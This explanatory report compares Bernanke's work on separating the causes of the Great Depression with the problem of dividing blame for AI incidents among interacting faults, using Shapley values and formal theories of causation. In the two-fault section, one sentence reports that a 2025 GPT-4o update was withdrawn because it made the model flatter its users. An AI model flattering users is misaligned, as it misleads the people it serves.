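# Bernanke on separating the causes of the Great Depression, and whether the same difficulty affects AI incidents

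## What Bernanke said about the causes of the Great Depression

The Great Depression was a worldwide economic collapse that began around 1929 and, in the United States, ended only with the Second World War. Economists have argued about its causes ever since. Ben Bernanke studied it for decades, chaired the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) from 2006 to 2014 and shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics. His published view is narrower than the claim, sometimes attributed to him, that nobody can separate the Depression's causes. His view is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because people who investigate AI failures also face several suspected causes at once and want to know how much each one mattered.

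### The collapse and its suspected causes

In *Money, Gold, and the Great Depression*, a speech at Washington and Lee University, Bernanke (2004) said that US output fell nearly 30 percent between 1929 and 1933 and unemployment rose from about 3 percent to nearly 25 percent. Prices fell nearly 10 percent a year in the early 1930s, and the money supply (currency plus bank deposits) shrank by about a third. By comparison, in the severe recession of 1973–75, output fell 3.4 percent and unemployment rose from about 4 percent to about 9 percent.

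Between December 1930 and March 1933, about half of US banks closed or merged. Bernanke's Nobel lecture, *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations* (2022), gives a lower figure for 1929–33, close to 40 percent of some 25,000 banks. The US economy began to grow again after Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, but unemployment stayed in double digits for the rest of the decade. The timing of the Depression varied considerably in other countries. Germany's economy began to decline before 1929. Some countries were recovering by 1931 or 1932, while others were still in deep depression in 1935.

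The main suspects are these:

- Monetary contraction. The Federal Reserve let the money supply shrink, which dragged down prices and output. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz made this case in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963).
- The gold standard, under which countries fixed their currencies to gold and so to one another. A country on gold had to follow when others tightened money.
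- Bank failures and the loss of credit. Banks that failed, or feared failing, stopped lending to firms and households that had nowhere else to borrow.
- Debt deflation. Prices and incomes fell while debts stayed fixed in dollars, so borrowers cut their spending or defaulted.
- Rigid wages. Wages fell more slowly than prices, which made workers more expensive to employ, and employers cut jobs.
- A fall in spending that did not start with money, such as the drop in consumption in 1930 or a crash after the overbuilding of the 1920s.
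- Trade barriers. Teaching material from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis mentions protectionist policies, but holds that they did not cause the Depression alone, any more than the stock market crash did.
- Government limits on wage and price cuts after 1933, which may have slowed the recovery.

Several of these causes overlap. A failing bank destroys deposits, which are money, and stops making loans, which are credit. Falling prices ruin borrowers, whose defaults then ruin banks.

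### From one country to many

By the late 1970s the American debate over the causes of the Depression had stalled. Economists agreed that money, prices and output had fallen together and later risen together. Friedman and Schwartz held that the shrinking money supply caused prices and output to fall. The economist Peter Temin replied in 1976 that much of the shrinkage was passive, meaning that the money supply fell because output had fallen, since people who earn and spend less need less money.

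In his lecture *The Macroeconomics of the Great Depression*, published in a journal in 1995, Bernanke (1994) said one reason the two sides could not settle the matter was that they had concentrated on the United States, "on one data point, as it were". He acknowledged in a footnote that Friedman and Schwartz, and also Temin, had made useful comparisons with Canada, but nobody had studied the other countries systematically.

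A country's Depression is only "one data point", even with monthly statistics on banks, prices and factories, because all those months belong to one slump in which most things got worse at the same time. Bernanke used his own work as an example. In 1983 he had shown that the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing firms helped to predict monthly industrial production, even after he allowed for earlier movements in money and prices. Susan Green and Charles Whiteman pointed out in 1992 that these failures spiked in 1931 and 1932, as the economy took its second plunge. Any series with a spike in those months would have "predicted" the plunge, whatever caused it. Bernanke conceded that his evidence was not conclusive, and attributed this to its reliance on a single case.

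Bernanke addressed this problem by comparing more countries. Some had banking panics (waves of withdrawals that force banks to close) while others did not, and some stayed on the gold standard for years after others had left. Comparing them raised the number of observations from one to "twenty, thirty, or more". In the 2004 speech, he likened this to medicine, where a researcher cannot reliably work out the causes of an illness from one patient and diagnosis gets easier with more patients. He also reported that economic historians had come to "a broad consensus about the causes of the Depression" over the previous twenty years or so. The consensus centred on money and the gold standard, and the main evidence was that countries that left gold earlier tended to recover earlier.

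Bernanke thought that economists had isolated at least one cause of the Great Depression, the monetary one, well enough to be confident that it mattered a great deal. His view is nearly the opposite of the claim that nobody can separate the causes.

### What he left open

On 9 May 2005, an interviewer asked Bernanke about Temin and Barry Eichengreen's view that modern research had substantially explained the Depression. "I think we will never have the full story," he answered in the interview, published as *Ben Bernanke* in the book *The Economics of the Great Depression*. He said economists could not fully explain why wages adjusted so slowly, or what banking and currency crises did apart from their effect on money, and were only beginning to understand why the effects were so large. But in the same answer he said that no theory could explain the timing and spread of the Depression without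 money, finance and the gold standard.

The recovery of 1933–37 was even less settled. Bernanke said economists "haven't yet parsed" that period into monetary-financial, real (such as productivity), and wage-price components, though he did not say that doing so was impossible. He accepted that the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which held wages and prices up, had slowed the recovery. But he doubted that it explained the whole delay, because countries without such a programme also recovered slowly.

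Bernanke's 2022 lecture comes closest to the claim people attribute to him. Bank credit and the money stock moved so closely together that he called it "difficult to separate the roles of money and credit" without bringing in other considerations. His example was March 1933, when Roosevelt closed every bank, let the sound ones reopen and cut the dollar's tie to gold. The rapid growth that followed fits both explanations. Monetarists attribute it to the rise in the money supply, while those who stress credit say that steadier banks could lend again and that the Federal Reserve no longer had to raise interest rates to keep its gold.

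Even so, Bernanke proposed a way to separate the monetary and credit explanations, which was to ask whether people in the early 1930s had expected prices to fall. If they had, borrowing would have looked expensive because they would have to repay in dollars worth more, and firms would have had good reason not to invest. If the fall surprised them, more of the damage came through debts that borrowers could no longer afford, which supports the credit explanation. Bernanke judged that the fall was mostly a surprise. He still saw no clear consensus on the relative importance of money and credit, and he asked for research to measure their contributions more precisely. This is compatible with the consensus of 2004, because economists can agree that monetary contraction was a major cause and still disagree about how much of the damage it caused.

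A reviewer of Bernanke's collected essays, in Law & Liberty's *Causes of the Great Depression*, went further than he did and concluded that economists "can't agree on the past". Bernanke himself did not call the causes inseparable in the 1994 lecture, the 2004 speech or the 2005 interview. None of the three concerns AI, so anyone who applies his argument to AI has to show that the two cases are alike.

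### Counterfactuals, the but-for test, identification and natural experiments

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one stated thing been different. Friedman and Schwartz offered a famous one about Benjamin Strong, who headed the New York Federal Reserve Bank and in practice led the whole system until he died in October 1928. They argued that had he lived, the Federal Reserve would have avoided many of its mistakes. In his speech *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday*, Bernanke (2002) said, "We don't know what would have happened had Strong lived." In the *Ben Bernanke* interview, he added that the alternative has to be something that could plausibly have happened. The Federal Reserve of the 1930s could have chosen a different policy, and could even have given up gold, as a few countries did, but it could not have created a modern financial system. On this view, blaming the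 Federal Reserve means claiming that some feasible policy would have turned out better.

The but-for test counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Bank failures are a good example. Before the Federal Reserve opened, city banks dealt with panics themselves through associations called clearinghouses. They temporarily stopped paying out cash, identified the sound banks, and lent to them. Once the Federal Reserve existed, the big banks no longer saw this as their job, and in the early 1930s the Federal Reserve did not do it either. Friedman and Schwartz concluded that without this change far fewer banks would have failed, and that the money supply, prices and output would then have fallen less.

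Canada complicates this. It had no significant bank failures, but it had tied its currency to the dollar, and its output fell as much as US output. Friedman and Schwartz took this to mean that monetary contraction caused the fall in output and that bank failures were only one way to produce that contraction. Bernanke objected that Canada, a commodity exporter unusually dependent on the American economy, was not typical. The result of the test also depends on which outcome is being explained. The recession began in August 1929, more than a year before the major wave of bank closures, so the closures cannot have started it. Whether output would have fallen nearly 30 percent without them is a separate question.

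Identification means showing that the evidence fits one causal account and not its rivals. When money and output fall together, the fall in money may have caused the fall in output, the fall in output may have caused the fall in money, or something else may have caused both, and the correlation is the same in each case. Banking crises raise the same problem. In *Banking Crises and the Federal Reserve as a Lender of Last Resort*, the historian Richardson (2013) calls the crises and the policy responses to them "obviously, endogenous", meaning that each was partly a product of the economic conditions it went on to change.

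One way to separate causes is to find a natural experiment, an event that changes one suspected cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Friedman and Schwartz searched American history for times when the money supply changed for reasons other than the state of the economy, and they found one in the autumn of 1931. After Britain left the gold standard in September, investors guessed that the United States would be next and began converting dollars into gold. To defend the dollar, the New York Federal Reserve Bank raised its lending rate to 2.5 percent on 9 October and to 3.5 percent a week later, even though the slump at home was a reason to lower it. That month 522 commercial banks closed, and the money supply, prices and output then fell faster. Because a run on the dollar prompted the rate increases, it is hard to argue that falling output caused the tightening.

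Bernanke was especially interested in an episode of monetary easing, because a sceptic can say of the tightening episodes that the economy was already declining and might have declined just as fast without them. Between April and June 1932, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve put money into the economy by buying large amounts of securities. Wholesale prices started to rise in July and production in August. Congress adjourned in July, the Fed all but stopped its purchases, and by late in the year the economy had relapsed. The episode is imperfect evidence, since Congress was presumably pressing for easier money because of the slump. Bernanke said that perhaps no single episode is convincing alone, and that the case rests on the same pattern recurring. He similarly called countries' staggered departure from the gold standard a "quasi-natural experiment", because politics and history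 strongly influenced when each one left.

### AI incidents

This report compares the Depression with AI incidents, which are much smaller events. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces in full the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so is an AI hazard, a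 distinction that the OECD's *Name it to tame it* also explains.

The word "indirectly" covers many cases. The reporting form that Perset and colleagues propose has a question about how the AI system relates to the incident, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, and human error. Respondents can tick as many as apply, but the form has no field for how much each one contributed.

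The factors discussed below fall into three groups, which the OECD form does not use. The model is the trained AI system, including the abilities and flaws it got from training. Deployment is how the model is used, including the instructions it gets, the tools and data it can reach, the people who use it and the checks on its output. The organisation is the company or agency behind the model and its deployment, including its decisions about testing, staffing, deadlines and oversight.

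In one of the OECD's examples, an AI diagnosis tool suggests a wrong treatment and a physician accepts it. Suppose, going beyond the example, that the software never prompted the physician to get a second opinion and that the hospital had cut the training that taught staff to question the tool. A better model, a required second opinion, or proper training might each have prevented the harm. All three failures may then pass the but-for test, but the test doesn't show what percentage of the harm to attribute to the model.

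The Depression and the hospital case raise the same two questions. Can investigators establish what would have happened without each cause, and so measure its effect? And when several causes produced a harm together, can investigators assign a share of it to each cause, or do several divisions fit the facts equally well?

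## Why interacting causes have no single set of shares

Investigators can know exactly what every cause of a harm does and still have no unique way to divide the harm among the causes. This is easier to see in an invented example than in a real one, because the facts are given and investigators don't have to discover them.

### Two faults and an 11-point rise

Suppose an AI system sometimes gives harmful answers. Fault A is a flaw in the model, and fault B is a missing check on the model's output. The table shows the percentage of uses that end in a harmful answer.

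| | Without fault B | With fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Without fault A | 1 | 3 |
| With fault A | 2 | 12 |

If these rates are exact and the four versions of the system differ only in the two faults, the faults together raise the rate by 11 percentage points, from 1 percent to 12 percent. How many of those points are due to fault A?

With both faults present, removing A lowers the rate from 12 to 3, a reduction of 9 points, while removing B instead lowers it from 12 to 2, a reduction of 10. These reductions total 19 points, although the two faults together raised the rate by only 11. In a system with neither fault, adding A alone raises the rate by 1 point and adding B alone raises it by 2, which explains only 3 of the 11 points.

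The difference comes from the interaction between the faults, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The check normally catches most of the flawed model's bad answers, so the flaw does little damage unless the check is missing. The interaction adds 12 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 8 points, which appear only when both faults are present. Removing each fault separately counts these points twice, and adding each fault separately leaves them out. Both calculations are correct, but neither gives shares that add up to the 11-point rise. OpenAI suspected a similar interaction when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. Changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model flatter its users.

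Epidemiologists have known about the problem since at least the 1970s. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed that a disease occurs when all the "component causes" in a set are present. As Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020) explain in *Educational note*, a disease usually has several such sets, and one component can belong to more than one of them. If a case of cancer needed both smoking and alcohol, removing either would have prevented it, so the case is attributable to each.

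In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) illustrated this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer very close to those in the two-fault example. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, 9 of the 12 cases (75 percent) are attributable to smoking and 8 (67 percent) to alcohol. These are fractions of all 12 cases, including the one that would have occurred without either exposure. Rothman and Greenland wrote that the sum of such fractions over all the causes of a disease "has no upper limit".

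Rothman and Greenland use an example from cancer policy to show why the fractions should not be expected to sum to 100 percent. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 percent was left over. Rothman and Greenland called this a fallacy, because a cancer that needed both cigarettes and asbestos counts toward both percentages. The 40 percent estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtracting the other percentages from 100.

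*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example about lung cancer. In its example, 35 of every 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and smoking get the disease, and 21 of those cases require both exposures. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 percent, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 percent (the manuscript misprints this as 61).

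Even the size of an interaction depends on the scale. In Rothman and Greenland's table, smoking multiplies the rate by four whether or not people drink, so smoking and drinking don't interact if we compare ratios, but they have an interaction of 6 cases if we count cases. Pearce and Greenland report the argument that counting cases is better for deciding what to prevent, because the costs usually depend on how many cases occur. By the same reasoning, percentage points suit the two-fault example if each harmful answer does about the same damage. Choosing that scale still doesn't determine how to divide the 8 points between the two faults.

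### Dividing the interaction with the Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing a joint effect is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It gives each cause its average added effect over every order in which the causes could be introduced. A adds 1 point if it comes first and 9 if it comes after B, so its average is 5. B adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after A, so its average is 6. The two shares sum to the joint effect of 11 points.

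For any number of causes n, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of causes that leaves out i, |S| is the number of causes in it, and v(S) is the outcome when only those causes are present. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two faults, this fraction is one half for each of the two possible sets.

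Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two causes that would add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an effect is the sum of several parts, a cause's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

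Splitting the 11-point rise into three parts shows what each axiom does. One point appears whenever A is present, 2 points appear whenever B is present, and 8 points appear only when both are. B adds nothing to the 1-point part, so A gets all of it, and B likewise gets all of the 2-point part. The two faults are interchangeable in the 8-point part, so symmetry requires equal shares. Efficiency requires those shares to sum to 8, so each fault gets 4. By additivity, each fault's total is the sum of its shares, so A gets 1 + 4 = 5 points and B gets 2 + 4 = 6.

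Efficiency makes the shares add up, which is part of what people mean by shares. Symmetry splits the interaction equally. This is attractive as a principle of fairness between players, but it is harder to justify as a claim about causes, because nothing in the four rates shows that 4 of the 8 interaction points came from A. Without symmetry, A could get any fraction w of the interaction, so its share would be 1 + 8w and B's would be 2 + 8(1 − w). These shares sum to 11 for every value of w between 0 and 1, and A's share is larger than B's whenever w exceeds 9/16.

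| Rule | Fault A | Fault B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each fault to the sound system | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove each fault from the system with both | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Introduce A, then B | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Introduce B, then A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The Shapley value also depends on how investigators list the causes. Suppose the missing check is really two missing checks, an automatic filter and a human reviewer, and either one alone would have worked as well as both. The 8-point interaction now requires three causes, and each gets a third of it. The model's share falls from 5 points to about 3.7, only because investigators described the deployment in more detail.

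### When either fault is enough

In the two-fault example, the savings add up to too much. They add up to too little in cases of overdetermination, where more than one cause is enough on its own to produce the outcome. If either fault alone made a harmful answer certain, a system with both would still have produced the harm without A, because of B, and without B, because of A. Neither fault would then pass the but-for test, although the harm would not have occurred if both had been absent.

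Redundant causes can mislead people who study large groups as well as those who investigate single events. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, point out that when some people acquire two complete sets of causes of a disease, a study tends to underestimate the effect of each. A true cause can sometimes appear to have no effect.

Legal scholars have a test for such cases, the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed in a series of articles from 1985 onwards. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficed for the outcome, but would not have sufficed without it. Fault A forms such a set with the ordinary running of the system, and so does fault B. Both faults are therefore causes, as most people would want to conclude.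 But the test only classifies each condition as a cause or not a cause, so it does not produce shares.

*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, gives a more formal definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event. It describes a situation with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. This case needs only one equation, in which harm occurs if A or B is present. To test whether A is a cause, an investigator may hypothetically change the other variables, within limits, and ask whether the outcome then depends on A. If B is switched off, harm occurs with A and not without it, so A is a cause. The same argument shows that B is also a cause.

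The result depends on which hypothetical changes are allowed. Under Halpern's 2015 revision, investigators may hold other variables only at their actual values. Since B was present, they can no longer switch it off, and removing A alone changes nothing. The cause is now the pair of faults, and each fault is only part of it. The revision is useful when one cause produces the harm before another can act. If the logs show that the flawed model had already produced the harm and that the missing check never came into play, investigators can hold the second fact fixed, and A alone is the cause.

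Philosophers and computer scientists have not settled on one definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account and compares twelve formal definitions. Halpern and Pearl hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a particular model of the situation, and they call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this dependence on a model makes judgments about particular events somewhat subjective, but not that it makes causation itself completely subjective.

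In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern went beyond whether something is a cause and defined its degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. In the overdetermined case, removing B is enough to make the outcome depend on A, so A's degree is 1/2, and so is B's. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

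These degrees are not shares in general, because they need not sum to 1 as they do in the overdetermined case. The degrees of the six supporters in the close election sum to 6, and two faults that were both necessary for a harmful answer would each have a degree of 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives another reason to distinguish degrees from shares. In its example, either player 1 or player 2 can bring about a result, but only together with player 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 is in both winning pairs. The Shapley formula accounts for this by giving player 3 two thirds and the others one sixth each.

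Chockler and Halpern also defined a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should expect given what they know. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, where one has a live bullet but none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The tenths result from not knowing who has the live bullet, so inspecting the rifles would remove them, whereas the halves in the overdetermined case remain even when people learn more.

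### Bricks, mortar and heredity

Philosophers and biologists argued about the same problem in the debate over nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), Lewontin distinguished two tasks. The first is finding out which of two alternative causes produced an outcome, such as whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many genes of small effect. Evidence can settle this, at least in principle. The second is dividing one outcome among causes that all contributed to it, which Lewontin held is "conceptually impossible" when the causes interact.

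Lewontin illustrated this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid is a fair measure of their contributions. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin argued that it is just as absurd to split a person's height into inches that came from genes and inches that came from the environment.

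Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem with the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in height across individuals into shares, rather than dividing any one individual's height. Lewontin replied that the result describes only the population studied. To apply his point to the two faults, suppose a company runs many copies of the system, half of them have fault A, and the faults occur independently. If 10 percent of the copies have fault B, differences in fault A account for 15 percent of the variance in the harm rate. If 90 percent have fault B, they account for 78 percent. The four rates are the same in both cases, and only the frequency of fault B differs.

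Lewontin added that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, as happens here. If fault B spreads from 10 percent of the copies to all of them, the copies no longer differ in fault B, but the variance more than triples because fault A now makes a 9-point difference everywhere. A manager who took "15 percent of the variance" to mean "15 percent of the problem" would badly misjudge what repairing the model could achieve.

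Rothman and Greenland describe a similar case in poultry. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, only one of which develops yellow shanks, will think the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will think it is environmental. Each farmer correctly explains the differences within his or her own flock. But every bird with yellow shanks needed both the genes and the corn, and there is "no reasonable way" to allocate a portion of the causation to either.

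In his 1988 article *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the question of how much each cause contributed to an outcome from the question of which cause made more difference to it, which people tend to confuse. The first question can be answered in Newtonian physics when gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, because each force has its own effect on the particle's acceleration and there is a rule for adding the effects. A plant's height cannot be divided this way between genes and environment, because genes without an environment produce no plant. Faults in an AI system are easier to handle than genes in one respect, since engineers can build the system without them and measure each fault's effect alone. But the separate effects of 1 and 2 points do not add up to the joint effect of 11.

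### Additive effects and chosen baselines

Shares are not arbitrary when the causes do not interact. If the system with both faults had a harm rate of 4 percent instead of 12, the interaction would be zero. Fault A would add 1 percentage point and fault B would add 2, whichever came first, and every rule in the table above would give the same shares. Lewontin accepted this and gave the two bricklayers as an example.

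His objection was that scientists assume additive effects too readily. Some call additivity the simplest hypothesis, and others treat it as a first approximation or point to a study that found little interaction. But a study that covers a narrow range of conditions can easily miss an interaction that is large under other conditions. An AI company would make the same mistake if it tested a flawed model only with the output check on, found a 1-point effect, and assumed the effect would be 1 point under all conditions.

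Average effects that add up can also hide interactions in individual cases. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people and two exposures. Either exposure alone makes the first person ill, while the second becomes ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects appear to add. The figures would be the same if one exposure harmed only the first person and the other harmed only the second. Additive rates therefore justify dividing a group's average harm into shares, but not necessarily dividing any one person's illness that way.

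Another reply is that shares become definite once somebody says what they are for. The philosopher Robert Northcott, who extended Lewontin's criticism of the analysis of variance, proposed measuring a cause's strength by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome at a stated baseline. With "no flaw" as the baseline, fault A's strength is 9 points in a system that also has fault B, but 1 point if the check is in place. An engineer who can't restore the check needs the first figure, and a buyer whose system has a working check needs the second.

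Choosing a baseline can even produce shares that add up. Suppose the check had been missing for years, users had tolerated a 3 percent harm rate, and the company then installed the flawed model. Someone explaining the latest increase in harm would start from 3 percent and attribute 9 points to the model, leaving 2 for the missing check. If the flawed model had come first, the same reasoning would attribute 1 point to it and 10 to the missing check. Two studies of the Depression can likewise give the same cause different shares, without either being mistaken, because they start from different baselines.

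Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, argued that causation does not come in degrees but that causes can contribute to an effect to different extents. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, compare the two main ways of measuring a cause's contribution. Northcott measures how close the cause came to being necessary, and Kaiserman measures how close it came to being sufficient. When lightning starts a forest fire, oxygen scores higher on necessity, because nothing burns without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. Lightning scores higher on sufficiency, because forests always contain oxygen but seldom burn. Kaiserman accepted in a later paper that none of the available measures is better than the others except for particular uses.

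Baron and colleagues conclude that philosophers should give up the idea of degrees of causation for particular events. When three people write a paper, one may have had the idea, another may have put in the most hours, and the third may have written most of the words. These facts matter for different purposes, and calling one of them "the" degree of causation adds nothing. Baron and colleagues make the same argument about legal responsibility, using the example of one company director who loses a million dollars through mild carelessness and another who loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence. A court that holds the second director more responsible can appeal directly to the negligence. Juries that set percentages of fault commonly weigh conduct as well as causation.

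Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg disagree in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026), because people use degrees of causation all the time and benefit from them. Someone with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped needs to know whether exercise or insulin contributed more, even if there are several ways to measure "more". They also cite experiments in which people's ratings are consistent and closely match Chockler and Halpern's formula. But another finding in the same literature is a reason not to treat such ratings as shares of an effect. If winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it was less likely, although the prize depended equally on both. An investigator might similarly blame a rare model flaw more than a missing check that everyone had got used to.

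The disagreement is mostly about whether to keep the word "degree". Illari and colleagues defend degrees but explicitly accept that there need not be a unique measure of them. Baron and colleagues use the same point to argue against degrees. Neither side offers a way to show that fault A's true share is 5 points rather than 1 or 9.

More data would not produce a single set of shares either. It does help with the lack of evidence that held up the American debate over the Depression. Economists in that debate were like an investigator who knew only the 12 percent in the two-fault table and had to guess the other three rates, which data from more countries, or more test runs, can help fill in. But in the two-fault example, all four rates were known exactly from the start. A billion more runs would confirm that the interaction is 8 points, and any part of those 8 points could still be assigned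 to fault A.

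## Comparing countries to separate the causes

To find out whether the fall in the money supply caused the fall in output or merely accompanied it, Friedman and Schwartz looked for times when the money supply changed for reasons unrelated to output, and for countries where it did not shrink.

### Four episodes in the United States

In his speech for Friedman's ninetieth birthday, Bernanke described four episodes that Friedman and Schwartz had used as natural experiments. The earliest began in the spring of 1928, when the Federal Reserve started to tighten money. The previous recession had just ended, commodity prices were falling and there was no sign of inflation, so the Federal Reserve had little economic reason to tighten. It was mainly worried about speculation on Wall Street. By July the New York Fed's lending rate had reached 5 percent, the highest since 1921. By August the Federal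 Reserve had cut its holdings of government securities from more than $600 million to $210 million, which took money out of the economy.

Output peaked in August 1929, and in the two months before the stock market crash, production fell at an annual rate of 20 percent and wholesale prices at 7.5 percent. The Federal Reserve's tightening counts as a natural experiment because it was a response to share prices, not output. But Bernanke conceded that output was growing strongly by 1929, which may have given the Federal Reserve another reason to tighten. More than a year also passed between the first tightening and the peak, so other causes could have contributed to the downturn.

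The causes are easier to separate in the tightening of October 1931, because the Federal Reserve was defending the dollar while American banks were failing and needed easier money.

Congress largely determined the start and end of the easing in the spring of 1932. Most Federal Reserve officials disliked the policy, partly because they mistook low interest rates for a sign that money was already easy. While the Federal Reserve was buying securities, the money supply shrank more slowly and bond yields fell, and a brief recovery followed.

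The last episode ran from January to March 1933. Roosevelt had won the election in November 1932, but the Constitution kept him from taking office until March, and he refused to commit to a policy before then. Many investors correctly guessed that he might devalue the dollar, so they converted their dollars into gold. This drained the banks and the Federal Reserve's gold reserves, more banks failed, and the money supply shrank again. The economy's deepest decline came between November and March. The experiment depends on the long wait for the inauguration, which had nothing to do with the slump. The investors' fears, however, were partly a result of the slump, since a new president would have had much less reason to devalue in a healthy economy.

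Each episode has a different weakness, so a sceptic needs a different explanation for each. But three of the four happened in the same slump, and no American episode can show how the economy would have done under a different currency system.

### Countries on and off gold

In a country on the gold standard, the money supply could shrink without any decision by the central bank. The money supply was usually a multiple of the country's gold, because central banks issued more cash than they held in gold and commercial banks held more deposits than cash. The world's stock of monetary gold kept growing through the 1930s. Bernanke pointed out in his 1994 lecture that the fall in money therefore had to come from a fall in the multiple.

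Much of that fall followed the failure of the Creditanstalt, Austria's largest bank, in May 1931. Depositors in many countries withdrew cash, and central banks scrambled for gold. Belgium's gold reserves grew by almost 90 percent between 1930 and 1932, yet its money supply fell by 11 percent. Bernanke argued that money supplies moved in jumps as these crises struck and did not simply follow output down. He accepted that economic conditions had influenced the crises, and he thought that comparing countries on and off gold gave stronger evidence.

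Friedman and Schwartz had already compared countries informally. China's currency was based on silver, which lost value against gold, so the yuan depreciated and China largely escaped the Depression until 1931. Britain left gold in September 1931 and reached its low point in the third quarter of 1932. France stayed on gold and did not reach its low point until April 1935. In 1980 Ehsan Choudhri and Levis Kochin added Spain, which never rejoined the gold standard after the First World War. They found that output and prices fell much less in Spain and in three Scandinavian countries that left gold in 1931 than in four countries that stayed on it. If the Depression had come mainly from changes in spending habits or productivity, a country's currency system should have made little difference.

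Bernanke's 1994 lecture put this comparison into a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay the same. He used annual data from 1931 to 1935 for up to 26 countries. For output, the equation is

Δyᵢₜ = αₜ + β × ONGOLDᵢₜ + γ × PANICᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Δyᵢₜ is the growth of manufacturing output in country i in year t, measured as the change in the logarithm of output, which is close to the percentage change when changes are small. ONGOLD is the fraction of the year the country spent on the gold standard, so a country that left at the end of September scores 0.75. Bernanke counted a country as having left if it devalued or imposed exchange controls, even if it never formally gave up gold. PANIC is the fraction of the year the country spent in a banking crisis, and e is the part of output growth that the rest of the equation does not account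 for.

The term αₜ is a set of yearly dummies, variables that give each year its own average growth rate. They remove anything that affected all the countries equally in a given year, such as a worldwide fall in demand, which leaves a comparison between countries in the same year. The dummies do not remove lasting differences between countries, such as those between French and Swedish industries.

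Bernanke first ran the regressions without PANIC. The money supply grew about 5 percentage points a year more slowly in countries on gold than in countries off it. Wholesale inflation was about 9 points lower and manufacturing growth about 7 points lower. All three differences were more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Over 1932–35 the gap in log output between countries off gold and countries on it added up to 0.310, so output ended up roughly 36 percent higher off gold (e^0.310 ≈ 1.36). Based on the yearly averages, output rose about 26 percent over the four years in countries off gold and fell about 8 percent in countries on it. The two groups changed as countries left gold, and by 1935 only 16 percent of the sample, the equivalent of about four countries, was still on it.

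### Why some countries left gold earlier

Governments did not decide at random whether to stay on gold. If some hidden strength led a country both to leave gold and to recover, the effect of that strength would show up in the regression as an effect of leaving gold.

Bernanke gave two replies. One was that politics and beliefs had largely decided which countries left the gold standard. French governments wanted to protect Raymond Poincaré's 1920s stabilisation of the franc, and even the French Communists believed in sound money. Economic conditions in 1929 and 1930 had been similar, on average, in the countries that left gold in 1931 and those that did not.

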